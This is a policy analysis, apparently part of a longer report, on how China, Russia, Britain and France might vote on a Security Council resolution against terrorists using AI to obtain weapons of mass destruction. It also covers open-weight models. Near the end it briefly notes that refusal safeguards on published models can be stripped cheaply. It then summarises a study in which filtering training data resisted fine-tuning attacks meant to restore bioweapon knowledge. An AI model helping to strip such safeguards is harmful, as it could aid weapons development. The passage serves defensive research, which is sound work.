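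China is unlikely to be the only permanent member to veto a narrow resolution on AI-enabled WMD. None of its lone vetoes concerned proliferation, and it would find a vote against a ban on terrorist weapons hard to explain to the developing countries whose support it wants. If the other four agreed on a text that repeated the duties of Resolution 1540 and applied them to AI, China would probably vote in favour. It might abstain if the text left out peaceful uses or set standards written by Western governments.

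China could still veto a resolution alone over some provisions. It would have strong reasons to block a draft that authorised states to stop its ships, sent inspectors to its AI companies, endorsed American chip controls or accused a Chinese developer of helping terrorists. These would affect its security and economy more directly than the peacekeeping mission in Guatemala, which it vetoed alone.

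The small number of lone vetoes also understates China's influence, because governments often change a draft to avoid a veto. China's success over interdiction in 2004, for example, does not appear in any voting record. China coordinated the regular consultations among the five nuclear powers from August 2024 to August 2025, and in its white paper it calls them an important platform for building trust. If the five negotiated an AI resolution privately, in those consultations or in New York, China could insist on changes without publicly threatening a veto.

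## What Russia wants

Russia and China both want the United Nations to coordinate international work on AI, but Russia objects to the Security Council taking part. In September 2025 China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Council that its role in managing AI risks was indispensable, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Later in the same debate Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said he found it hard to see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate. Russian diplomats raised some version of this objection at each of the Council's four main meetings on AI between 2023 and 2026. They have not said how Russia would vote on a draft resolution about terrorists using AI to obtain WMD, but Russia's record on WMD terrorism is more encouraging than its speeches on AI.

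### Russia's objections from 2023 to 2025

At the first meeting, in July 2023, Polyansky doubted there was anything for the Council to discuss. He said that Britain's concept note contained no concrete arguments connecting AI with peace and security, and that experts would probably need years to establish what the risks were. He had asked a chatbot whether AI threatened international peace, and it listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats, but he presented the answer as support for his view that the connection was "somewhat artificial". Albania's ambassador, who spoke just before him, had warned that AI could help people design advanced biological weapons. Polyansky did not respond to that point, although diplomats in these meetings mostly read prepared statements.

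The UN's official record shows that he also opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and any attempt by one country to impose its rules on others. He wanted governments to lead in regulating AI and companies to follow the law of each country where they operate.

In December 2024, Russia's representative spoke mostly about American conduct. The representative argued that the United States had written rules for world trade and climate policy, then exempted itself from them, and would do the same with AI. According to the UN transcript, the representative also complained that Washington had blacklisted four more Russian technology companies the week before.

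The same speech included the claim that it was premature, at the very least, for the Council to consider AI's effect on "other non-proliferation and disarmament aspects", and Polyansky repeated this almost word for word nine months later. This is the closest Russian diplomats have come to discussing a resolution on AI-enabled WMD risk. Both speakers made the claim after remarks about military AI, and neither mentioned terrorists, so they may not have had a text like Resolution 1540 in mind. A Russian diplomat could still quote them to oppose such a text.

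In the same 2025 speech, Polyansky said nobody fully understood the risks of AI. He also warned about an AI race, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, led its report with that warning, but he did not ask for limits on AI developers or for any decision by the Council. Russia is well behind the United States and China in frontier AI, so it can criticise the race with little harm to its own companies.

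He also attacked the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as exclusive, and said their documents could not serve as a basis for future work. The Seoul statement of May 2024 has some of the clearest international language on AI and WMD terrorism, but a sponsor who wanted Russia's vote would do better to use the statement's ideas without citing it.

### Repkin's case against the Council in 2026

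Alexander Repkin, another Russian deputy ambassador, set out the objections most fully at France's briefing on 23 September 2026. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports much of his speech in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He argued that Western states dominate the Council and might use it to protect their lead in AI, and that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard properly.

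Western countries hold a larger share of Council seats than of UN membership. But only six of the fifteen members in 2026 belong to NATO, three short of the votes needed to pass a resolution, and Russia could veto one anyway. NATO countries also held six seats in April 2004, when Russia co-sponsored Resolution 1540. Russia was willing then to let the Council write rules for the whole world, so its complaint about membership probably reflects its worsened relations with the West more than a settled view of what the Council may do.

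Repkin also said that governments decide at the national level how to keep people in control of AI. His examples were reducing the types of target a system may attack, limiting where and for how long it operates, and being able to switch it off. These are sensible precautions for weapons, but they would not stop a model from helping a terrorist grow a pathogen, and the meeting was about frontier models. Leaving the decision to national governments is compatible with Resolution 1540. Repkin also said that states should take proper measures to prevent violations of international law when people develop and use AI, which a sponsor could quote to support a duty to supervise developers.

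Repkin's last condition was that any dialogue on AI should be inclusive, take place between governments and proceed by consensus. He said that Russia did not object in principle to such a dialogue, or to studying what AI means for international peace and security. This was a small change from 2023, when Polyansky called the connection between the two artificial. But Repkin thought it counterproductive to look only at AI's risks, as he said the French concept note did.

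### Whether Russia follows its own argument about forums

Repkin wanted diplomats to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks in the UN's new Global Mechanism on information security, and military AI in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Russia's record strongly suggests that its support for the first is sincere. It introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on information security in 1998, and in 2018 it proposed a working group open to every UN member. A successor to that group agreed in July 2025 to set up the permanent Global Mechanism. Russia also started the negotiations that led to the UN convention against cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024. In these talks Russia has generally pressed for binding rules, while the United States and its allies have often preferred voluntary ones. Russia therefore has no general objection to international law on digital technology.

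Russia's record in Geneva is more mixed. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that the governments in the expert group there had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. They adopted a report on 4 September 2026, and Russia joined the consensus. Three weeks later, Repkin praised the report to the Council for its working definition of autonomous weapons, its common ground on international law and its provisions on human control. He took the report as proof that the forum works, and asked other governments not to undermine it.

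In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but finds that its definition leaves important questions open. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor that is merely capable of feeding data to a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text did not reflect all the progress governments had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

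The convention's 128 member states did not agree in November to start those negotiations, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) does not identify the governments responsible. Russia has argued for years that the existing laws of war are enough, and the consensus rule lets any country block the start of treaty negotiations.

Russia's votes in the General Assembly suggest that it values the consensus rule in Geneva more than inclusiveness. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution to hold talks on autonomous weapons, open to every UN member, in New York. The same month, only Russia and North Korea opposed a resolution on military AI in general. Russia could object that the Assembly was duplicating work in Geneva, but not that it excluded developing countries. Unlike the Geneva forum, however, the Assembly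 can adopt a text without Russia's consent.

Russia is less insistent on consensus when it has the votes. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian resolution on AI in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, the text says AI should not be the privilege of a few countries or companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses. Western states opposed it, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The resolution is not binding, so passing it by majority is less serious than imposing a duty that way would be, but the vote came only two months after Repkin had asked for consensus. The 79 supporters were well under half of the UN's 193 members, whereas the American and Chinese resolutions on AI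 in 2024 both passed without a vote.

The forum argument is therefore a poor predictor of whether Russia would veto a resolution. Russia tends to prefer bodies where it can block a text it dislikes, and the Security Council is one of them. Neither forum Repkin recommended covers terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon. The specialised body that comes closest is the Council's own 1540 Committee, where Russia can block any decision. Russia might find it easier to discuss AI there, during the review due by December 2027, than to accept a separate resolution.

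### Russia's proposals on WMD terrorism

Russia has helped to start four major international efforts to keep WMD from terrorists:

| Initiative | Russia's part | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against nuclear terrorism | Submitted the first draft in the 1990s | The General Assembly adopted it in April 2005, and it took effect in 2007 |
| Resolution 1540 | Co-sponsored it in 2004 | It remains in force; members disagree about the work of its committee |
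| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Launched it with the United States in 2006 | It grew to 89 countries, but official meetings stopped after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine |
| Convention against chemical and biological terrorism | Proposed it in 2016 | Governments never began negotiating it |

The Global Initiative was a voluntary partnership that Presidents Bush and Putin announced in St Petersburg. Its members practised detecting smuggled nuclear material, tracing its origin and responding to an attack. The United States and Russia chaired it together, so it depended on their cooperation. It stopped when relations between them broke down, and it does not appear to have resumed. Resolution 1540 survived that breakdown, probably in part because its duties are legally binding and do not depend on two governments organising meetings.

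Russia's unsuccessful proposal of 2016 is the most relevant to AI. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented it to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva while Islamic State was using chemical weapons in Syria and Iraq. He first proposed a treaty on chemical terrorism, which Russia soon extended to biological weapons. The treaty would have required states to make such attacks a crime and cooperate in prosecuting those responsible. Russia argued that existing treaties dealt mainly with states and left a gap for terrorists. The United States and several allies doubted that the gap was large, since Resolution 1540 already requires national laws against these acts. Some critics also suspected that Russia wanted to draw attention away from chemical attacks by its ally, the Syrian government.

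Russia's proposal was unlikely to succeed in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. Having made it, though, Russia would find it awkward to oppose a resolution on AI and biological terrorism. It had asked for new binding law against non-state actors, for national governments to enforce, and a narrow Council resolution could have the same features. Russia could reply that it wanted a treaty open to all states, but it had already accepted a binding Council resolution on the subject in 2004.

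Russia also has a direct interest in preventing terrorist attacks with AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. In March 2024, Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. The Russian government would not want the next group of attackers to have a toxin, or to learn from an AI model how to make one.

### What Russia might ask in return

No Russian official seems to have said publicly what Russia would want in exchange for supporting a resolution on AI and WMD. But Russia has made related demands elsewhere, and its diplomats could raise them in the negotiations.

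Russia's best-documented demand is for access to technology. Besides the 2024 complaint about blacklisted companies, Repkin asked in 2026 for fair and non-discriminatory access to AI for all states. In July 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, said that AI should not serve only a narrow circle of states and corporations, according to Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026). Russia would therefore probably ask for a paragraph on access, and might try to add criticism of unilateral sanctions. China would probably support the paragraph on access and perhaps the criticism of sanctions, while the United States would resist anything that seemed to condemn its export controls.

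Russia might also ask for sanctions relief. It did something similar in March 2022, when Lavrov demanded written American guarantees that the new sanctions over Ukraine would not affect Russia's dealings with Iran. This held up talks on restoring the Iran nuclear agreement until he said Russia had received the guarantees. But later that year Russia let the Council renew the 1540 Committee without any known concession on sanctions. Substantial relief would also be a very large concession for one vote. The Council did not impose the sanctions over Ukraine and cannot lift them, so Washington would have to make any such bargain separately, and European governments would decide on their own sanctions.

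Russia would probably also raise the subject of biological laboratories. In 2022 it sought a Council investigation of laboratories in Ukraine. Later that year, at a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, it also wanted states to report military biological work they carry out abroad. That it would do so in talks about AI is only an inference, but a draft resolution on biological weapons would give it the opportunity. The United States would probably see a reporting requirement as a revival of Russia's accusation against it over the laboratories in Ukraine. Both countries could more easily accept a sentence reminding all states to comply with the convention.

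Russia could also ask the Council to encourage negotiations on the treaty it proposed in 2016. This might be the easiest concession for the other permanent members to make, because a paragraph beginning with "calls upon" would not oblige them to conclude a treaty.

### When Russia would abstain and when it would veto

Russia would probably vote for a short text that applied the duties of Resolution 1540 to AI, left enforcement to governments and created no new body. It could describe such a text as an extension of a resolution it had helped to write, without having to accept the Council as a general regulator of AI. Russia would be more likely to support the text if the United States or China consulted it early, as the permanent five consulted one another in 2003 and 2004.

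Russia is more likely to abstain if Western governments wrote the draft and required states to test AI models. It has fewer advanced AI developers than the United States or China, so it would worry less about the burden of testing than about who set the standards. If each state could choose its own tests, and many developing countries supported the text, Russia could repeat its objections to the forum and let the resolution pass. It has already allowed two Council texts that mention AI, Resolution 2840 and the counter-terrorism statement of September 2026.

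Russia would probably veto a draft that gave foreign inspectors or an independent panel power over Russian laboratories, or that made the tests of American and British institutes binding on everyone. It would have a strong motive to veto even a modest text if the sponsors tied it to an accusation against Russia. Britain, for example, holds Russia responsible for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, and Russia could veto a resolution about terrorists if the preamble mentioned that attack. Russia's veto of the 2024 space resolution suggests that Chinese abstention and wide support among developing countries would not deter it.

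A Russian counterproposal would not necessarily lead to a veto. Russia withdrew its rival draft on the 1540 Committee in 2022 after a late concession. If Russia answered a Western draft on AI with a text on chemical and biological terrorism, the Western sponsors could test whether it wanted to bargain by offering to include part of that text.

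## What Britain and France want

If the United States did not write a resolution on AI-enabled WMD, Britain and France would be the most likely sponsors. Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI, and France its first on frontier models. Both also signed the Seoul statement of May 2024, which linked AI to Resolution 1540. Neither has said anything to suggest that it would veto a ban on terrorists using AI to obtain these weapons. But they may not want a binding resolution enough to propose one, because both have put their effort into other kinds of agreement.

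### British policy since Bletchley

Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, despite objections from some Conservative politicians. China joined the summit's declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. A country that sponsors a Council resolution could easily get the same result as Britain, with Chinese agreement on the dangers but not on a shared way to test for them.

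Sunak argued against rushing to regulate, and the institute he founded, now the AI Security Institute, relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. Labour's 2024 election manifesto instead proposed binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After the party won, the King's Speech of July 2024 included a vaguer commitment to legislate. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill, which does not seem to have reached Parliament. When the government set out its plans for AI on 30 November 2026, it promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention an AI bill, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

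Britain would have to write new law if the Council required states to test frontier models. The United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers carry out some Council decisions by order, without a new act of Parliament, but they would be unwise to regulate a whole industry that way. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down orders made under the act that froze suspected terrorists' assets, because Parliament had not clearly authorised such a serious interference with people's rights. A ban on terrorists' use of AI would be much easier to implement, since British law already makes it a crime to develop or possess biological and chemical weapons.

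In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Critics suspected that the government simply wanted to stay close to Washington, which it denied. Three days after the summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave chemical and biological weapons as an example of what it would study. The timing somewhat supports the official explanation, but the new name also suited an American administration that disliked talk of "AI safety".

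British statements to the Council have also become more specific about weapons. Britain's ambassador, Woodward, said in *technological progress serves as a force for peace* that the Council must stay ahead of emerging threats, and named AI and engineering biology among the technologies that create them. In December 2024 her deputy, Kariuki, acknowledged that AI could escalate conflicts and cause harm, but spoke mostly about peacekeeping, human rights and aid to African research laboratories. On 24 September 2025 David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, listed "ultra novel chemical and biological weapons, ultra accessible to malign actors" among the dangers of AI, according to the government's text of his speech, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. He welcomed the chance to build safeguards for military AI, but did not ask the Council to adopt anything. He said that the only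 way forward was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use AI and introducing it safely.

### The plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has chosen the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, as his main forum for AI. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's presidency and seek common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). His foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, repeated the plan in the Security Council the next day. Miliband agreed with the heads of the AI companies that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent a disaster, ABC News reports.

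On 30 November Burnham gave the proposed agreement a name, the "Manchester Compact", after the city that will host the G20 leaders in November 2027. It would have four parts:

- People keep control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

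Only the last part touches on terrorists, and it does not mention weapons. If governments agreed on how to test models, the compact could still give negotiators of a later binding resolution some of the technical terms they now lack. Burnham said the AI Security Institute would publish details of proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, said in a written answer to Parliament on 27 November that the government would announce its full priorities after the summit.

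Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 during the financial crisis. At the 2009 London summit, leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards that national regulators then put into law. The board's standards are not binding, but governments adopted many of them because the crisis had hurt them all and their banks depended on one another. AI has not yet done comparable damage. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Britain will first have to win consensus on technical standards and faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements within its own government.

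All five permanent members of the Council belong to the G20. If they accepted a paragraph at the Manchester summit on keeping biological weapons from terrorists, Britain could take much the same words to New York and ask why anyone would object to making them binding. But the five might still not vote for a resolution, since governments accept things in non-binding communiqués that they would reject as legal duties. The G20 can also act without a reluctant member, as it did in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and the other governments issued a declaration anyway. An agreement without the United States would be little use for AI rules. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

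### France and the comparison with the atom

The Paris summit of February 2025, which President Emmanuel Macron chaired with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had a different emphasis from Bletchley. Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration that favoured open, inclusive and sustainable AI but contained little about weapons. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. That September, France's delegate told the Security Council that AI was the century's major technological revolution and must promote peace and the common good, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

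The break-ins of summer 2026 made French officials speak more urgently. In an article of 30 October, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot explained that he had convened the Council because of these accidents, which happened although OpenAI and Anthropic had promised better security. He described Hugging Face, one of the victims, as a Franco-American platform, so France had a national interest as well as a diplomatic one. He also thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every such incident.

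France had told the Council that AI spreads biological and chemical expertise, but Barrot's article leads with accidents. A French draft might therefore begin with secure testing and incident reports and treat terrorism as one danger among several. Such a draft would be broader than the text the permanent five are most likely to accept.

At the Council meeting on 23 September, Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN framework, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Such a mechanism is almost exactly what Kratsios told the same meeting the United States would not accept.

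Objections to the concept note that France circulated before the meeting seem to have been more about what it left out than what it proposed. Russia complained that it dealt only with AI's risks. Concept notes usually give the background to a meeting and list questions for the speakers, and published accounts of this one do not mention a request for a resolution.

Barrot also said that the world must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then". Governments built those nuclear controls through negotiated agreements rather than Security Council orders. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear facilities and punish violators, with no government able to veto the penalty. The Soviet Union refused to give up the veto in such cases and wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. In June 1948 it vetoed a Council resolution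 endorsing the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency, with narrower powers, did not begin work until 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. France did not join the treaty until 1992.

Governments therefore regulated nuclear technology mainly through treaties that each state could choose to join, and the Council's general order on non-state actors came almost sixty years after the first bomb. Barrot may have meant only that governments should act together. If he meant the nuclear comparison more literally, it implies a new agency or treaty, which would take much longer than a resolution. His article presents the September meeting as the first stage of a long, irreversible regulatory effort.

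### EU law and French industry

France is the only permanent member in the European Union, and the EU's AI Act already imposes the kind of duty the United States has rejected. Since August 2025, developers who offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

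The binding articles of the EU's AI Act do not mention weapons of mass destruction, but its preamble includes among systemic risks the possibility that a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 tells developers how to assess that risk. The code is voluntary, but developers who sign it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

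A resolution that required states to make developers test for these dangers would therefore change little for France. It would also burden the largest American developers less than the Trump administration's objections suggest, because they already have to do such assessments to sell in Europe. This is unlikely to reassure the administration. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against regulating American technology companies more tightly, and he would see a French draft that resembled the AI Act as an attempt to apply European rules worldwide.

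French governments have their own doubts about regulation. In November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European companies such as Paris-based Mistral. Macron warned at the time that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced. France lost most of that argument, and the EU's AI Act included binding rules. Since then France has accepted the European duties while asking for lighter rules and more investment. It would gain from a resolution that held foreign competitors to duties its own companies already have, but it would probably resist standards stricter than Europe's.

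Britain has no equivalent law, though British companies that sell a sufficiently powerful model in the EU have to follow the European one. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company. If the British government wanted to test DeepMind's models against the laboratory's will, both Google and the US government could complain.

### Whether either has asked for a binding resolution

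Neither Britain nor France appears to have publicly called for a binding Council resolution on AI and WMD, or on AI in general. Their main requests since 2025 are below. Burnham's remarks of 22 September are taken from a paraphrase in a Danish report.

| Date | Speaker | What the speaker asked for | Likely form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Lammy, Security Council | "New safeguards and guardrails" | Not specified |
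| March 2026 | British delegation, Security Council | "Clear recommendations to strengthen the resolution" (Resolution 1540) | The committee's 2027 review |
| 22 September 2026 | Burnham, General Assembly | A common set of global principles and standards | G20 agreement |
| 23 September 2026 | Miliband, Security Council | One set of global standards so that "AI development is safe" | G20 agreement |
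| 23 September 2026 | Barrot, Security Council | "The international community must now regulate AI" | Common rules and a mechanism within the UN |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham, parliamentary committee | "Agreeing a 'Manchester Compact' on AI safety" | G20 agreement |

If a permanent member had proposed that the Council bind every state on AI, reporters would very probably have led with it. But news reports quote only parts of what Miliband and Barrot said, so one of the two could have mentioned a resolution in passing.

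Britain's request of March 2026 comes closest to the subject. A recommendation from the review could lead to a new resolution, as the 2016 review led to Resolution 2325. But Britain did not connect the request to AI or say that it wanted new binding duties.

In September 2024 Britain was also among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, along with the United States and the EU. The convention binds states that ratify it, but it does not cover national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Britain's signature shows that it does not object in principle to binding international law on AI, though a Security Council resolution on weapons would impose quite different obligations from a treaty on people's rights.

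### What a sponsor can and cannot do

The sponsor of a resolution has considerable control over its first version. Any Council member can submit a draft without a seconder and ask for a vote. Britain, France and the United States write many of the Council's resolutions, which diplomats call "holding the pen", so British and French officials have more practice at drafting than most. If the sponsor starts with a single page about terrorists, other members have to argue for adding model testing, whereas a sponsor who starts with a framework for AI safety has to defend every clause.

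Sponsors can also arrange meetings to build support. Britain's next turn as Council president should come in the first half of 2027, before the Manchester summit and in time for the review of the 1540 Committee. It could hold a briefing on AI and biological weapons during that month.

During the negotiations, sponsors decide which changes to accept, but a concession to one government can lose them the support of another. If they accept the wording China and Russia want on access to technology, they could easily lose American support.

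Countries outside the Council can co-sponsor a draft, which makes a veto more embarrassing. African and Latin American co-sponsors would help Britain and France most, because Russia would find it harder to describe the text as Western. But co-sponsors without a Council seat cannot vote, and 65 of them did not stop Russia from vetoing the space resolution in 2024.

A sponsor can insist on a vote when it expects a veto, but the draft will not become binding if it is vetoed. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it. The Assembly can then recommend that states do what the vetoed draft required, but a recommendation would not oblige them to pass laws. Sponsors sometimes withdraw a draft to avoid defeat. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a second resolution on Iraq after President Jacques Chirac said France would vote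 against it. They had also been struggling to find the nine votes needed to pass it.

Unlike the other permanent members, Britain and France have not used their vetoes since 23 December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft resolution that deplored the American invasion of Panama. Both have since signed a code of conduct against voting down credible attempts to stop mass atrocities, and France has campaigned for permanent members to suspend the veto in such cases. With this record, neither could easily threaten to veto a weak text on AI to get a stronger one.

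Their votes on Ukraine in February 2025 illustrate this. The United States proposed a resolution that called for an end to the war without mentioning Russian aggression. Britain and France tried to amend it but failed, partly because Russia vetoed European amendments. They then abstained and let the resolution pass, although either could have vetoed it and Ukraine matters more to them than AI does.

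### Breaking with Washington

Britain has strong reasons not to provoke the United States over AI. On the day of his General Assembly speech, Burnham announced work on a partnership between the two countries' defence ministries on AI and autonomous systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) notes that Burnham launched it alongside a push for global rules that Trump rejects. Britain also leases its nuclear missiles from an American stockpile, and its AI Security Institute depends on American companies for access to their models. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement to encourage investment and joint research, but Washington suspended work on it within three months over unrelated trade disputes, so British ministers know such cooperation can stop abruptly.

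*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Britain suits the role because it is close to the United States and has brought China into AI talks before. It is less convincing as a broker with Russia. Burnham warned of growing threats from Moscow in the same speech in which he offered Britain as a bridge, according to *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (Carter, 2026).

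France depends less than Britain on the United States for its defence, because it builds its own nuclear weapons and missiles, and it led the opposition to the Iraq war in 2003. It has also gone further than Britain on AI. It signed the joint statement of December 2025, which Britain did not, and asked for a global mechanism with Trump's adviser in the room. But it would gain little from a draft that the United States vetoed. The veto would formally record the American objection and might make the administration less willing to discuss a narrower text later.

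Britain and France sometimes vote against American wishes. In November 2024, June 2025 and September 2025 they supported drafts demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, and the United States vetoed all three. Elected members had written those drafts, so Britain and France could disagree with the United States without leading the challenge. On AI, they might likewise vote for a binding text that an elected member such as Denmark or Liberia proposed, but decline to be the lead sponsors of one that Trump had already rejected.

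France is therefore more likely than Britain to submit an ambitious draft, but Britain is more likely to submit one that passes. Britain helped write Resolution 1540, has better evidence than any other government on what AI models can do, and would probably clear its text with Washington first. But it would need American backing for a binding text, as in 2003, and so far Burnham has proposed a compact on AI safety rather than a ban on terrorist weapons.

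## How open-weight models and industrial policy stand in the way

Any government that drafts a binding resolution will have to decide how to treat AI models that nobody controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it, whereas people can use a closed model only through its developer's service. A duty modelled on Resolution 1540 would be hard to apply to published weights, and most of the permanent five have commercial or strategic reasons to want more open-weight models.

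### Why controls on materials do not suit weights

The guards, border checks and export licences that Resolution 1540 requires work because dangerous material is limited in quantity and has a physical location. Once the authorities had seized the centrifuge parts from the ship BBC China in 2003, Libya could not use them. Model weights are a computer file, and copying them leaves the original in place. Even a model with two trillion parameters fits on one large hard drive. An export licence doesn't help after the weights are published, because people can download them without the developer sending them.

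A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer screen requests, suspend users or withdraw the model, as it could with a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute warns that open weights can spread harmful capabilities irreversibly and that people can remove the safeguards quickly and cheaply. It has also seen "more limited progress" in defending open-weight systems than closed ones, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

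A state can control an open-weight model only before its release, and only if the developer is within the state's reach. One permissive government can therefore undo the controls of all the others. Smuggling has the same effect to a degree, but a smuggler has a limited stock to sell, whereas anyone can download a model once it is released.

Export law has long exempted published technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, excludes technology "in the public domain". Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" partly by reference to such arrangements. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, but the rule did not cover published weights. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

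Washington has since placed an export-control order on Anthropic's closed core AI model and then withdrawn it, according to a July 2026 bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. A government can impose and lift such an order only while the company alone holds the weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects one research group's estimates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results on hacking ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 sets of test questions.

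| Source | Period | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | 4 |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | April 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | After January 2025 | General | 4–6 on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

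The difference between public and private tests probably matters most. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the longer estimates may be more accurate.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranks differently depending on the skill tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that the model had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, or building the visible parts of websites and apps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking.

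None of these estimates measures ability in biology. Epoch AI's index of general ability allows a rough comparison between open-weight models and those used in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which were the leading models of mid-2025. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model of spring 2025, scores 147.3. The margins of error overlap, and a high general score does not guarantee skill in virology. Still, people can probably now download a model about as capable as the ones in the trial.

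That trial found no clear benefit to novices, so the models already in circulation may not be very dangerous. But closed models have improved since then. If open models stay four to ten months behind, they will match today's closed models during 2027. A duty that applied only to closed models would give governments until then to tighten other defences, but it would not keep the capability from terrorists permanently.

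### Whether safeguards can survive publication

Most safeguards work by training a model to refuse dangerous requests that it could answer. Developers of open-weight models have begun trying to keep models from learning the dangerous information at all, by filtering it out of the training text.

The UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons. Filtering kept the models from acquiring this knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of material that had been removed. That was more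 than ten times as long as safeguards added after training lasted. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation and did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

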